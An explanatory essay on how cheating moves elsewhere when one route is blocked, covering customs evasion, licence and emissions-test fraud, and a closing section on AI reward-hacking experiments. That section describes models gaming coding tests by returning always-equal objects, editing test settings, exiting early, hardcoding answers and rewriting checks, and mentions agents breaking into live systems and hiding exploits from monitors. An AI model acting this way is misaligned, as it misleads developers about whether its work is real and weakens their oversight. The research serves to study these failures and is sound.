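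In a randomised trial that began in October 2018, the researchers also had customs label some risky declarations for later review. Inspectors scanned more of the labelled shipments but did not report more fraud or collect more tax. Inspectors may have expected the presidential election to bring in new customs leaders who would not follow up. Scanning a container may also have been an easy way to look diligent.

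### Importers who changed routes in the Philippines

Importers in the Philippines could avoid a customs reform through an exemption the government had already provided, whereas IT staff at Toamasina had to create a way around the reform there. *Can Enforcement Backfire?*, Yang's study of a 1990 crackdown, examines a requirement that private firms inspect goods from nine Asian countries before shipping. Shipments worth less than $5,000 were exempt, so importers split large orders or understated their value. The government cut the limit to $2,500 in May 1990 and to $500 that November.

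The share of imports arriving in shipments worth $500 to $5,000 fell by 1.7 percentage points relative to imports from other countries, while the share going to export processing zones rose by 2.7 points. Factories in these zones could import materials without paying duty or having them inspected, and local informants told Yang that some goods ended up on the domestic market. Some firms may have moved to a zone and used the exemption legally, but the government lost the duty either way.

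For a product such as paper, a tariff 10 points higher added about 1.6 points to the shift into the zones. The tariff should have made no difference if importers had wanted only to avoid the delay of an inspection.

Yang's model explains how a crackdown can even increase evasion. Splitting shipments costs little to set up, but each extra parcel adds packing costs and risk. Using a zone requires a factory there, or a partner who has one, but after that each shipment is cheap. In the model, an importer who owes duty D and evades a share s of it gains:

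D × s − c × s² − F

In this model, c measures how quickly costs rise with evasion, and F is the setup cost. The best choice is to evade a share D / (2c). The table uses invented numbers, with c at $100,000 for small shipments before the crackdown, $200,000 after it, and $62,500 for the zone. F is zero for small shipments and $20,000 for the zone.

| Duty owed | Small shipments before | Small shipments after | Zone |
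|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Evades 50%, gains $25,000 | Evades 25%, gains $12,500 | Evades 80%, gains $20,000 |
| $50,000 | Evades 25%, gains $6,250 | Evades 12.5%, gains $3,125 | Evades 40%, loses $10,000 |

The larger importer switches to the zone and evades 80% instead of 50%, because the setup cost is now worth paying. The smaller one keeps using small shipments and halves its evasion. This fits Yang's finding that goods with higher tariffs and larger import volumes moved most.

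Yang estimates that the crackdown brought in $21.9 million of duty on small shipments over 15 months but lost $33.3 million through the zones. That implies a displacement rate of about 1.5, though the uncertainty ranges from close to 0 to about 3. The government also spent $25.3 million more on inspection fees, net of the fees it saved on goods that moved elsewhere, so it would have lost money even if total evasion had stayed the same.

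Evidence from countries joining the World Trade Organization (WTO) suggests that gaming can also move elsewhere when a reform directly removes an official's discretion. Customs officers could use their own judgement to value goods before their country joined, but afterwards they generally have to accept the price on the exporter's invoice. The rule is mainly meant to stop officers from overvaluing goods, but it also leaves a corrupt officer less room to approve a false price.

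Javorcik and Narciso, in *WTO Accession and Tariff Evasion*, compared the import records of 15 countries that joined the WTO between 1996 and 2008 with the export records of Germany, France and the United States. Before a country joined, a tariff 10 percentage points higher was associated with a 6.5% larger gap between the prices in the two sets of records. After it joined, the link disappeared. In Ecuador, which had five extra years to adopt the invoice rule, the link lasted until that period ended, so the rule itself probably caused the change.

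But after joining, a tariff 10 percentage points higher was associated with a gap of almost 11% in the quantities recorded. Officers who have to accept the invoice price can still choose not to count the goods. Importers also appeared to label goods as similar products with lower tariffs. Javorcik and Narciso found no change in the gap in total value, which suggests that importers had replaced false prices with false quantities and labels.

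## Driving licences in India and emissions certificates in Mexico City

Importers who can no longer declare a false price can still declare a false quantity. Similarly, a machine that replaces an examiner may accurately test the wrong car or driver. In Mexico City, technicians passed dirty cars by measuring the exhaust of clean ones. In the Indian state of Punjab, investigators allege that agents sent stand-in drivers to automated test tracks. An earlier experiment in Delhi, where examiners still judged the driving themselves, found that human judgement worked very badly. It also suggests which checks are hard to get around.

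### Licences for people who could not drive

To get a car licence in Delhi in 2004, an applicant had to prove his age and address, pass a written test for a learner's licence, wait at least 30 days and then pass a road test. The official fees came to 450 rupees, about $10. *Does Corruption Produce Unsafe Drivers?* (Bertrand, Djankov and colleagues, 2006) followed 822 men through this process. The study left women out because every woman in its pilot had dropped out.

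The researchers divided the men at random into three groups. Men in the bonus group could earn 2,000 rupees, over a third of the average employed participant's monthly salary, by getting a full licence within 31 days of getting a learner's licence. The lesson group got free driving lessons, and the comparison group got neither. When participants returned with their licences, a driving school gave them a surprise test. It began with basic questions, such as which pedal was the brake, and anyone who couldn't answer them failed without going on the road.

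| Group | Licence holders who failed the surprise test outright | Licence holders who had used an agent | Success at first official road test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 61% | about 78% | 65% |
| Bonus | 69% | about 78% | 67% |
| Lessons | 11% | 59% | 68% |

The last column covers only men who started without an agent and took the official test.

The bonus raised the share of men who got a licence from 37% to about 65%. Most of the extra licences went to people who couldn't drive. About 45 of every 100 men in the bonus group got a licence but failed the surprise test, compared with about 23 of every 100 in the comparison group.

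Learning to drive helped applicants get a licence much less than being in a hurry did. In the working paper, the lesson group was only slightly more likely than the comparison group to get a licence, and the difference was not statistically significant. The version published in 2007, *Obtaining a Driver's License in India*, reports that the lesson group did get more licences, so driving skill probably had some effect.

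Driving skill hardly counted in the official road test. In each group, about a third of the men who took the test had to retake it or hire an agent, although those in the lesson group drove far better. Men who later failed the surprise test had, if anything, done slightly better with the official examiners than men who passed it. Bertrand and colleagues conclude that examiners failed applicants arbitrarily, which pushed them towards agents. Carelessness could also explain why results were unrelated to skill, but not why an agent's clients could skip the test.

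### What agents could not arrange

More than 70% of the men who got a licence hired an agent, a private go-between who deals with the transport office. Only 12% of the agents' clients took the road test, compared with 94% of those who did not hire one. The clients spent about 1,300 rupees in total, while the others spent 580. Only seven men said they had bribed an official directly. The researchers did not observe agents paying officials, but payments seem the most likely reason officials let clients skip the test.

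To find out what agents could do, the researchers sent actors to 224 of them with different problems.

| The actor's problem | Agents who offered to get the licence |
|---|---|
| Could not drive and had no time to learn | 100% |
| Had no proof of age | 80% |
| Had no proof of address | 50% |
| Needed the full licence in under 30 days | 8% |
| Could not return to hand in forms and have a photograph taken | 5% |

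Agents charged only about 60 rupees more for someone who couldn't drive. They charged considerably more to get round a missing document.

Bertrand and colleagues suggest that agents could remove a requirement only if an official's superiors would struggle to check later whether it had been met. Superiors could look in the file for proof of address and compare the dates on the two licences to see whether 30 days had passed, but they could not tell from the file whether the applicant could drive. If this explanation is right, a driving test that leaves a recording should be much harder to skip.

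Recording the driving test might not be enough on its own. The photograph tied the licence to one person's face, so an agent could not easily send somebody else to the office. A recorded test needs a similar link between the applicant and the person at the wheel.

Requiring a document also protects the public only if somebody checks for it. Two decades later, auditors in Punjab sampled 120 learner's licences and found no evidence of age and address on file for 17 of them.

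### Automated test tracks

On an automated track, applicants drive a marked course, usually with manoeuvres such as a figure of eight or reversing. Sensors and cameras record mistakes, such as crossing a line. This can test how well someone controls the car, but not how they would cope with a busy junction.

Prayagraj, in northern India, has a new track of this kind. The inspector supervising the tests there said that some applicants were hesitant because they feared failing (Hindustan Times, *Driving tests go hi-tech with automated centre in Prayagraj*, 2026). They may have expected the machine to be harder to satisfy than a human examiner.

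Between August and November 2024, state auditors inspected four of Punjab's 32 automated driving test tracks for the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Audit Report on State Revenues for the period ended March 2024* (2025). The tracks had no face recognition cameras to check that the person taking the test was the applicant. They also lacked the radio readers meant to follow the car and identify the driver. Motor vehicle inspectors did not monitor the tests at two tracks. The painted lines had faded, and weeds had grown over three damaged surfaces.

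The auditors did not report any faked tests, but this equipment would have been unlikely to catch a stand-in driver. SmartChip, a contractor for Punjab's licensing system, had already said it was introducing biometric checks to catch proxy candidates, according to Governance Now's *In Punjab, getting a driving licence will now be easier*.

The transport department told the auditors that it had ended its contract with the firm managing the tracks. It planned to test an AI video-analysis system at the Mohali track to "eliminate human intervention". The state legislature did not receive the audit until March 2026, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General of India, and by then the police had made their own discoveries.

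### The 2025 raids in Punjab

On 7 April 2025, Punjab's Vigilance Bureau, which investigates corruption, raided transport offices and test centres across the state. It arrested 24 people and opened 16 police cases, according to ThePrint's *Mann govt changes Punjab Vigilance Bureau chief*. Most of those named were private agents, but the bureau also took action against two employees of a transport office, one of them a data entry operator.

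The Tribune's *Punjab vigilance raids hit work at state transport offices* describes two methods of cheating on the tracks that the bureau suspected. In the first, an agent provided a car and a competent driver, who took the test in the applicant's name. The sensors would have measured this drive correctly. In the second, agents and officials took old footage of someone who had passed and uploaded it under the name of a new applicant, who never drove.

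Face recognition would make the first method harder, but it wouldn't necessarily stop the second if staff could still attach any video to any name. Preventing that would require the camera to send its footage straight to a system that local staff can't edit. Software could also compare each new video with the old ones, since two genuine drives never produce identical pictures. Investigators noticed the same car in many of the tests, but this is weaker evidence than identical footage because a driving school might lend one car to all its pupils.

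Some of the alleged bribes had nothing to do with the sensors. Two men in Jalandhar allegedly took 2,000 rupees to bring forward a test appointment, which a track does not prevent. In August 2025 the bureau opened a case over fake licences for heavy vehicles. It accused a state driving-skills centre, private agents and transport officials in Gurdaspur of working together, and arrested four people, including a motor vehicle inspector, according to 5 Dariya News' *Vigilance Bureau busts RTA-State Driving Centre nexus* (2025). The auditors had also sampled 120 cases in which drivers added another class of vehicle to a licence, and found that the driving certificate was missing from the records in half of them.

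These accounts describe arrests and allegations, not convictions, and the investigators were under political pressure. In late April the state government suspended the bureau's chief and two senior officers for failing to catch two fugitive transport officials. It returned the two officers to their old posts 23 days later, according to *Driving Licence Scam* (Malik, 2025). The firmest evidence from Punjab is therefore the audit, which showed that the tracks could not check who was driving. It did not establish how often anyone took advantage of this.

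Nobody can calculate a displacement rate for Punjab either. Stand-in drivers may have replaced simple bribes to examiners, but measuring how far they did would require figures on bribery from before the state built the tracks.

### Another car's exhaust

Emissions tests in Mexico City left far better records. The city has required cars to pass a "smog check" twice a year since 1990, and its computer records for 2003 cover every test on 1.6 million vehicles. The economist Paulina Oliva used these records in *Environmental Regulations and Corruption* (Oliva, 2015) to estimate that 9.6% of owners paid a bribe of about $20 to get around the rule. An earlier version (Oliva, 2012) describes the method in detail.

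In a smog check, a technician put the car on rollers and connected a probe to its exhaust pipe. A computer measured four gases at two speeds. The technician couldn't enter the readings by hand and didn't see them until the certificate had printed. Every centre had to buy approved equipment and software and make its surveillance video public. The environment ministry made surprise visits to check the machines.

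But a technician typed in the car's details from its registration card. For a bribe, the technician could leave a clean car on the rollers, measure it a second time and enter the details of a dirty one. Mexicans called the clean car an *auto madrina*, or godmother car. It usually belonged to another customer, who had come for an ordinary test. This is upstream manipulation, since the computer applied the limits correctly to whatever exhaust it received. The ministry's visits would not have caught it, because the machines were working properly.

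Fraudulent certificates seem to have been easy to buy. In 2002 undercover reporters took a car that exceeded the emissions limits to seven centres picked at random. Six sold them a certificate for a "tip" of $5 to $40.

### How to spot a borrowed reading

Exhaust readings usually vary much more between different cars than between repeat tests of the same car. When a testing centre records one car's readings for other cars, it therefore produces runs of suspiciously similar results. The table shows an invented example from one lane.

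| Time | Car in the record | Hydrocarbons | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | 1998, four cylinders | 62 | 410 |
| 10:05 | 1985, eight cylinders | 64 | 405 |
| 10:08 | 1991, six cylinders | 61 | 415 |
| 10:19 | 1996, four cylinders | 118 | 890 |

The first three cars have little in common, but their exhaust is almost identical. Probably all three readings came from the 1998 car.

Oliva's test looks for such runs across a whole centre. In simplified form, it estimates:

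reading = γ × previous reading in the same lane + effects of the car and the test + error

If nobody cheats, the previous customer's exhaust readings should not help predict this customer's, and γ should be zero. A positive γ means that consecutive readings resemble each other more than the cars' characteristics can explain.

This could have innocent causes. A lane's equipment might read slightly low, or a company might bring in several well-maintained vans together. Oliva therefore allowed for the lane, the time of day, and the car's make, size, age and mileage. She also allowed for the readings in neighbouring lanes. Cars that arrive together tend to spread across a centre, so a batch of similar vans should affect those lanes too.

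At the 5% significance level, 63 of the 80 centres showed signs of borrowed readings, compared with about four expected by chance. A second test flagged 75 centres by checking whether the real sequence of cars contained more close matches than shuffled sequences did.

Two other patterns support Oliva's explanation. Readings taken within five minutes of each other were more alike than those 15 to 20 minutes apart, as one would expect if the technician had tested the same car again. And in the most suspicious centres, a car's age predicted its recorded emissions less accurately, presumably because the computer had matched many readings with the wrong car.

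The main test could still miss cheating if a technician used a private car as the donor and only one customer at a time paid for the swap. The donor's own details would then never appear in the records, and there would be no second reading to compare.

### From suspicious centres to 9.6% of owners

The test can identify cheating centres but not individual cheats, so Oliva estimated the number of bribes by comparing centres. She used those with the least sign of cheating to estimate how likely each kind of car was to pass a fair test, then looked for an excess of passes among similar cars elsewhere.

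Suppose cars of a certain age and size have a 60% chance of passing an emissions test without a bribe, a bribe guarantees a pass, and 64 out of 100 such cars pass. If 10 of the 100 owners paid bribes, their cars would all pass, along with 54 of the other 90, for a total of 64. The four passes above the expected 60 therefore imply ten bribes, because six of those ten cars would have passed anyway.

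To explain why owners cheat, the full model assumes that they choose the cheapest of three options, with some random variation. They can take a fair test and risk having to repeat it, pay a bribe, or put off the test and risk a fine of about $79. Each test cost about $16, but every second attempt was free.

Suppose each visit also costs an owner $10 in lost time. An owner with a 70% chance of passing can expect to spend only about $6 on honest retests after the first attempt, and has no reason to pay a $20 bribe. With a 30% chance of passing, the expected cost of retests rises to about $39, so the bribe is cheaper. Nobody recorded the payments, so Oliva inferred the size of the typical bribe from the choices that owners seemed to make. A bribe of $20 is well within the range that the reporters had found.

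The 9.6% applies to older cars, which could not qualify for an exemption from the city's driving restrictions. It is probably an underestimate, because even the least corrupt centres may have sold some certificates, which would make the estimated fair pass rate too high and the excess too small.

### Retesting and engine tampering

Owners could also game the smog check legally by retaking it until they passed. A car's emissions vary from test to test, so a dirty car will sometimes pass by luck. In Phoenix, Arizona, 8% of cars that passed at the first attempt would have failed an immediate retest, compared with 32% of cars that failed once and then passed.

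Hardly any car owners in Mexico City seem to have had their cars repaired between emissions tests. About 80% of retests took place on the same day as the first test, leaving little time for repairs. Cars retested on a later day passed only slightly more often. From this difference, Oliva calculated that only 1.5% to 2% of the owners who retested had their cars repaired.

If the city had stopped technicians from using other cars' readings, some owners would have retested their cars repeatedly instead. Oliva simulated a policy that ended cheating and made retests more expensive. In the 2012 version of the paper, the policy cut emissions by 1,443 tons and saved lives worth $1.5 million, but it cost owners $3.7 million. The published version puts the reduction at 3,708 tons, still at a high cost to owners. This large revision suggests the result depends heavily on the model's assumptions.

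Borrowed readings may have replaced an older trick, tampering with engines so that dirty cars would pass. The environment ministry was worried about tampering, and in 2002 it added checks on other gases, such as oxygen, which reveal when an engine is not burning fuel normally. Signs of tampering in the test data then fell. The new checks could not catch readings borrowed from donor cars, because a clean donor car does burn fuel normally.

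This looks like displacement, but the timing is uncertain. The reporters bought their certificates in 2002, from technicians who assured them that the method wouldn't damage the engine, so borrowed readings may already have been common. Tampering can seriously damage cars with computerised engines, so it would have become less attractive anyway as more people bought these cars. To show that the checks caused a switch, someone would have to run Oliva's test on records from before 2002.

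### Reading the car's own computer

In March 2016, Mexico City had its first air quality alert in 13 years, and the government blamed corruption at the test centres for keeping dirty cars on the road. From July, inspectors had to read the emissions recorded by a car's on-board computer instead of measuring them at the exhaust pipe, according to AFP's *Mexico cracks down on capital's car pollution* (2016). The rule was due to last at least six months and applied to cars made after 2006, about two-thirds of those in the capital.

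An on-board computer monitors the engine during ordinary driving, so a lucky reading on test day matters less. This doesn't by itself prevent substitution, because a technician can plug the test cable into a different car. Federal prosecutors in the United States have charged emissions testers with this practice, known there as "clean scanning".

Many cars' computers also store the vehicle's identification number. If the test software reads that number and rejects a car that doesn't match the registration, cheats can't pass just by substituting another car. They would also have to forge the computer's reply, which takes special equipment or some technical skill. The switch to on-board computers could therefore make cheating considerably harder, mainly because it allows a check on the car's identity.

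The one-third of cars that lacked a suitable computer still took exhaust tests. These older cars are likely to be the dirtiest, and their owners have the most to gain from a bribe, so the new method probably covered much less than two-thirds of the cheating. The government promised a central monitoring system to stop inspectors from manipulating the tests on these cars. If that system ran something like Oliva's statistical test every night, it could flag a suspicious lane by morning. Technicians who knew about it could space out their use of a donor car, but each bribe would then take more time.

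### Whether machines made cheating harder

In Delhi, an official could let anyone skip the road test, and 70% of licence holders in the comparison group never took it. In Mexico City, a technician had to spend time running a clean car on the rollers to fake a pass, and about a tenth of owners cheated. The machine probably explains only part of the difference. Owners in Mexico City also had less need to cheat, because many old cars could pass a fair test, whereas most of the new licence holders in Delhi could not drive.

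Machine measurement does not seem to have made cheating expensive. An agent in Delhi added about 720 rupees to the cost of a licence, or $16 at the time, not much less than the $20 bribe in Mexico City. Prices in India have roughly tripled since then, so the agent's charge would be about 2,000 to 2,500 rupees in 2025. The alleged bribes for licences and tests in Punjab ranged from 1,500 to 7,000 rupees, with 5,000 a common figure. An opposition legislator put the top price at 15,000, according to News Arena India. The tracks may have raised the price of a dishonest pass, but the Punjab figures come from a different state and mostly from a few arrests.

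The clearest sudden change came when the state of Madhya Pradesh began, on 27 October 2026, to verify people's identity by webcam during the learner's test, which covers road rules and does not involve a track. *Indore Learning Licence Test Pass Rate Crashes From 93% To 52%* (Yadav, 2026) reported that the pass rate in the city of Indore fell from 93% to 52.4% in the first four days, when 293 of 559 applicants passed. About 73 people passed each day, whereas the city had issued nearly 400 learner's licences a day before the change.

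The number of people taking the test must also have dropped, from roughly 430 a day to 140. That would fit with agents having taken the test for their clients and stopped when the webcams arrived. But honest applicants may have put off the test until they understood the new system, and some may have failed because of technical faults. Four days is also too short for agents to find a way around the cameras, so the pass rate could easily rise again.

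A lower pass rate would not prove that an on-screen or track test had improved, since Delhi's examiners failed about a third of the people they tested regardless of how well they drove. It would be more informative to compare districts with and without automated tracks by giving new licence holders a surprise driving test, like the one Bertrand and colleagues used.

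## What AI models in training do when one exploit is blocked

Researchers can copy an AI model partway through training, block an exploit for one copy, leave it open for another, and count what each copy does next. This is close to rerunning a year in Mexico City with a different emissions test to see what the same car owners would have done, which nobody can do. Researchers can also check every answer against a better test that was not used in training.

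### How training by reward works

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, a scorer rates each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The scorer may be a program that runs tests, another AI model, or a model that predicts which answers people would prefer. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with others at the same task:

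advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose a model writes eight programs for one problem. One passes the tests and scores 1, and the other seven score 0. The average is 0.125, so the passing program has an advantage of about 2.6 and each of the others about −0.4. The algorithm then makes programs like the passing one more likely, whether that program solved the problem or gamed the tests.

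The score is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for the result developers want. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the way training compresses what people want into one number. People want answers that are true, useful, safe and well reasoned, but very different answers can earn the same score. For example, a checker that looks only at the final answer scores a sound proof and an invented one the same. If the invented proof is easier to produce, training will tend to favour it.

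An exploit, like any other trait, can spread during training only if it appears in some of the model's outputs. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that how common a behaviour is at the start and how much advantage it earns help to predict how it will develop during reinforcement learning. In a small simulation, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) showed that a trait can spread without being useful because it tends to occur alongside whatever earns the reward.

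### Three exploits, with two of them blocked

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained an open model with 14 billion parameters on programming problems, rewarding it for the share of tests its programs passed. The testing software had three known flaws, each of which let a program pass without solving the problem. They used a more complete set of tests, kept out of training, to check whether the programs worked.

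The researchers counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the flawed tests and less than 10% on the complete ones. During training, the pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 86%. The pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% around step 100, then fell to 12%. (A step is one round of attempts followed by one adjustment to the model.) From about step 164 onward, hacks made up more than 25% of answers, and their share eventually levelled off near 65%.

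At about step 180, when roughly 40% of answers were hacks, the researchers copied the model and continued training the copies under different rewards. They did not tell the model that anything had changed. For three of the copies, they blocked two exploits and left one open. The table shows how often each copy used its remaining exploit 60 steps later.

| Exploit left open | How it fools the tests | Share of answers |
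|---|---|---|
| Always-equal object | The program returns an object that counts as equal to any correct answer | 61% |
| Settings file | The program adds a file that makes the testing software report failures as passes | 54% |
| Early exit | The program shuts down the testing software with a success signal before it records a failure | 49% |

Blocking two of the three exploits did little to reduce hacking. The remaining exploit appeared in 49% to 61% of answers, compared with about 65% for all three combined in the original run.

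The displacement rate depends on how common each exploit would have been without the blocks. If each would have made up a third of the 65%, blocking two removed about 43 percentage points of hacking and the remaining exploit rose by 27 to 39 points, a displacement rate of roughly 0.6 to 0.9.

Beigi and colleagues also tested whether the model could explain the exploits. They showed it a fixed set of hacked programs and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether weak tests would pass it, and how. Two other AI models graded the replies. The probe score is the share of programs for which the model answered all three questions well. In the three copies, the score for the remaining exploit started to rise 12 to 17 steps before the copy began using that exploit more. A developer who ran such probes during training might therefore get a little warning of which exploit the model would turn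 to next.

### When every known exploit is blocked

In a fourth copy, the researchers blocked all three exploits. The probe score fell only from 0.74 to 0.73. The model could still recognise the old exploits, but this doesn't show whether it had found a new one. The ordinary tests in this copy were still incomplete, so other shortcuts may have existed.

Models can still game a test that blocks these three exploits. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four models on tests with the same flaws. To audit the results, they built a stricter test that defeated all three exploits by running each program separately and comparing its answers as plain text. Two of the models still passed some of these stricter tests, mainly by hardcoding the expected answers into the program instead of computing them. The researchers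 never used the stricter test as a reward, but if they had, training would probably have made hardcoding more common.

Beigi and colleagues trained a fifth copy of the model on the complete tests, which they treated as the true reward. Within 20 steps, hacks fell from 40% of answers to 6%, and later to 3%. Sound solutions recovered to nearly half of all answers, so the problem was solved by the usual measures.

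But the probe score was still about 0.7. The researchers brought back the flawed tests after 80 steps on the complete ones, and hacking returned to 25% of answers in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

Beigi and colleagues think that the true reward stopped the model from using what it had learned about exploits but did not remove it. Hacking may also have returned so quickly partly because hacks still made up 3% of answers, so the flawed tests could reward them immediately, whereas a new model first has to find an exploit by chance. The experiment can't separate these explanations because none of the copies started from a model that had trained for just as long without hacking.

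There is some direct evidence that the knowledge matters. When the researchers removed patterns in the model's internal activity that went with high probe scores, the hacking rate fell by 26 percentage points. Coding accuracy without a flawed test to exploit fell only from 61% to 59%. But ordinary failures also became more common, and the researchers don't present the change as a fix without drawbacks.

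The probe score collapsed only when the researchers gave a copy of the model random scores. It then fell from 0.74 to about 0.15 in 70 steps. This has little practical use, because random scores can't teach a model to program either.

The main risk for a developer is probably reusing old tests. A developer who repairs a flawed test and sees hacking drop to 3% might reasonably move on, then add another set of tests with the same flaw months later. It is uncertain how far the result applies elsewhere, because the experiment covered only programming and three exploits the researchers already knew about. The smallest model they trained, with 1.5 billion parameters, hacked only 8% of the time, so some of these effects may appear only in more capable models.

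### When honest work earns too little

Models sometimes abandon an exploit and then return to it, even though no one blocked it. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, gave two small models permission to edit the code that tested their programs, but never suggested that they do so. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test.

Both models began rewriting the tests almost at once, but their new tests still checked the answers, and their own programs failed them. Rewriting earned little reward, so between about training steps 10 and 25 the models mostly tried to solve the problems, but they could not solve many. They then went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with commands that only printed a message and could not fail. The same pattern appeared in all five repeat runs for each model.

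Whether and when the models returned to hacking depended on how much reward they could get from honest work. When Wu and Tang included easier problems, one model kept solving them and never returned to hacking, while the other solved fewer and did return. The researchers also limited how many correct solutions could count towards each adjustment. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to hacking. This is fairly strong evidence, because the limit changed the reward for honest work without changing the problems or the exploit.

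The formula for advantage helps explain the result. If several honest programs in a group pass, a hack scores no better than they do and earns only a modest advantage. A hack earns a large advantage when it is the only program in the group that passes. Blocking an exploit is therefore likely to work better when the model can solve the task honestly. Developers often have to train on very hard problems to improve a model, and on those problems they can expect more attempts to find another exploit.

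### Patching simulated regulations

Programming tests have a limited number of flaws, and engineers can usually fix one completely. Laws and regulations are harder to repair, because a new clause can leave the original gap open. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) studied this by training a model in 72 simulated systems of rules. They based 32 of these on real regulations, but removed the later amendments that had closed known loopholes.

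In each simulation, the model reads the rules and a scoring system, then writes six plans for getting a high score. A second AI model works out which actions each plan involves and what score they would earn. When a plan succeeds through a loophole, the system writes a patch, a new rule meant to close that loophole, and adds it to the instructions for the next round. Plans that break a patch earn nothing. The others earn more if they rank higher in their group or beat the best score so far.

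After ten rounds, the model's plans had exploited 61% of the loopholes that the real amendments had closed. The same model without training, but with a growing list of patches in its instructions, found 43%. In a simulation of airline ticket rules, a single plan touched on nine of the ten loopholes. One loophole was booking a cheaper flight to a more distant city and getting off at the stopover.

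The researchers extended training to 100 rounds for five sets of rules. In the table, "Real fixes matched" is the share of the historical amendments that closed loopholes the model found.

| Rules | Loopholes found | Patches added | Real fixes matched | Plans passing in last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal procurement | 46 | 42 | 80% | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 70% | 17% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 70% | 0% |
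| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 80% | 0% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 30% | 0% |

The system wrote 198 patches to deal with 219 loopholes, or nearly one each. This is partly because it wrote a patch whenever a loophole succeeded. But the ratio also suggests that most patches did not close a whole family of loopholes at once.

Liu and colleagues found that many patches banned the words or actions that had earned points but left the underlying gap in place. Suppose a town hall must hold a tender for any purchase above $100,000. One plan is to split a $300,000 order into four contracts signed on the same day. After a patch bans same-day splitting, the next plan is to sign the contracts a week apart. A rule that applied the threshold to the town hall's total purchases from each supplier in a year would stop both plans, though a buyer could still use several suppliers. In the drug patent and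 credit card simulations, later plans similarly kept the old method while complying with the wording of the patches.

The researchers pooled loopholes from several search methods and, in each of five rounds, closed the most common one remaining. Loopholes found through training lasted markedly longer than those from an evolutionary search, which combines and alters earlier plans without changing the model. On average, the two kinds needed a similar number of separate patches to close, so the number of patches alone did not indicate how long a loophole would last.

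The results in the table's last column look less bleak. By the final round, no plans were passing in four of the five simulations, and high scores had become rarer well before then in most of them. The patches may eventually have blocked nearly everything the model could think of, although the figure covers only one round. The long lists of prohibitions may also have begun to rule out harmless plans.

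With the penalties in the scoring system multiplied by up to 20, the model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of them. Making its plans less varied reduced the share of loopholes found from 70% to 57% in three simulations, partly because the model explored less.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the 61% figure. First, the model had probably read about some of these loopholes before the experiment. In the drug patent simulation, for instance, its patches followed the order of real US reforms in 2003 and 2013, then moved on to changes that Congress had only discussed. Second, Liu and colleagues also tested 20 sets of rules from invented worlds, where memory should help less. The model found 52% of the planted loopholes in these rules during training, while the untrained model found 61% when asked for many plans. Training on the historical rules still improved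 performance on the invented ones, so the model seems to have learned something general.

The model was also following its instructions, which were to score as highly as possible within the written rules. A traveller who asked for the cheapest legal ticket might be pleased with its advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how hard rules are to patch than about whether models will disobey instructions.

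### A clear policy and a way to report faults

In the experiments so far, a model that met a broken or impossible task could only solve it, fail or cheat. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave models a way to report the defect. She used nine programming problems with faulty tests, some of which rejected correct answers. Eight leading models attempted each problem five times under each condition.

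In one condition, models had a tool for reporting a fault to an independent authority. In another, they had a written policy that banned editing the tests and hardcoding answers. In a third, they had both. Gomez counted any edit to the tests as a hack, even if the model also submitted a correct program.

| Condition | Attempts with hacking | Hardcoded answers | Edited tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% | 50 | 35 |
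| Reporting tool only | 15.0% | 32 | 22 |
| Policy only | 9.7% | 12 | 23 |
| Both | 5.3% | 4 | 15 |

With both the tool and the policy, six of the eight models never hacked. The two Google models accounted for all 19 remaining hacks. Adding a single sentence against cheating to the instructions was less effective, and models hacked in 16.9% of attempts.

The number of test edits fell from 35 to 23. It should have risen if the policy had pushed models from hardcoding into editing the tests. Some models may still have switched, but too few to keep the total from falling.

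Models solved about half the problems with or without the two measures, and 153 of their 154 reports correctly identified the fault, so the reporting tool did not lead them to give up. They could already have mentioned the faults in their submitted answers, but they rarely did so until they had the tool. The tool's instructions said that reporting was always better than gaming the tests, and this advice may account for part of the tool's effect.

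Each zero comes from only 45 attempts, so the true hacking rate may be above zero. A model that hacked 6% of the time would have about a one-in-sixteen chance of producing no hacks in 45 attempts. There were also only nine problems, all of the same general kind.

A bigger difference from the other experiments is that Gomez tested finished models. Nothing rewarded them for hacking during the test, so they had no chance to learn that breaking the policy would be rewarded. Hu and colleagues put prohibitions in the instructions during training, which delayed and reduced hacking but did not prevent it. Their models rarely solved the problems honestly and had no reporting tool, so the two studies don't contradict each other. A policy that works well on a model now can lose its effect if training keeps rewarding violations. Models can also leave exploits out of their written reasoning, which makes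 violations harder for monitors to catch.

Developers could also reward accurate reports during training. According to Gomez, OpenAI proposed something similar after an internal cybersecurity test in which agents faced tasks that were impossible as set up. The agents looked for workarounds instead of reporting the faults, and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a major AI platform. OpenAI's proposed graders would reward an agent for recognising a broken task and stopping safely. This seems promising, particularly given Wu and Tang's finding that models hack more when honest work earns little reward. But the reward for reporting would itself be a proxy. If nobody checked the reports, a model could earn it by declaring difficult but sound tasks broken.

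### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

The copies in Beigi and colleagues' experiment all trained on one kind of task, but leading developers train their models on many kinds, with many scorers. This variety may discourage narrow tricks, since a trick that fools one scorer will often fail with another. It could also favour a more general strategy of working out what the scorer checks and producing that.

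Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for studying what models do when an exploit is blocked. It measures which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, including seeking reward for its own sake.

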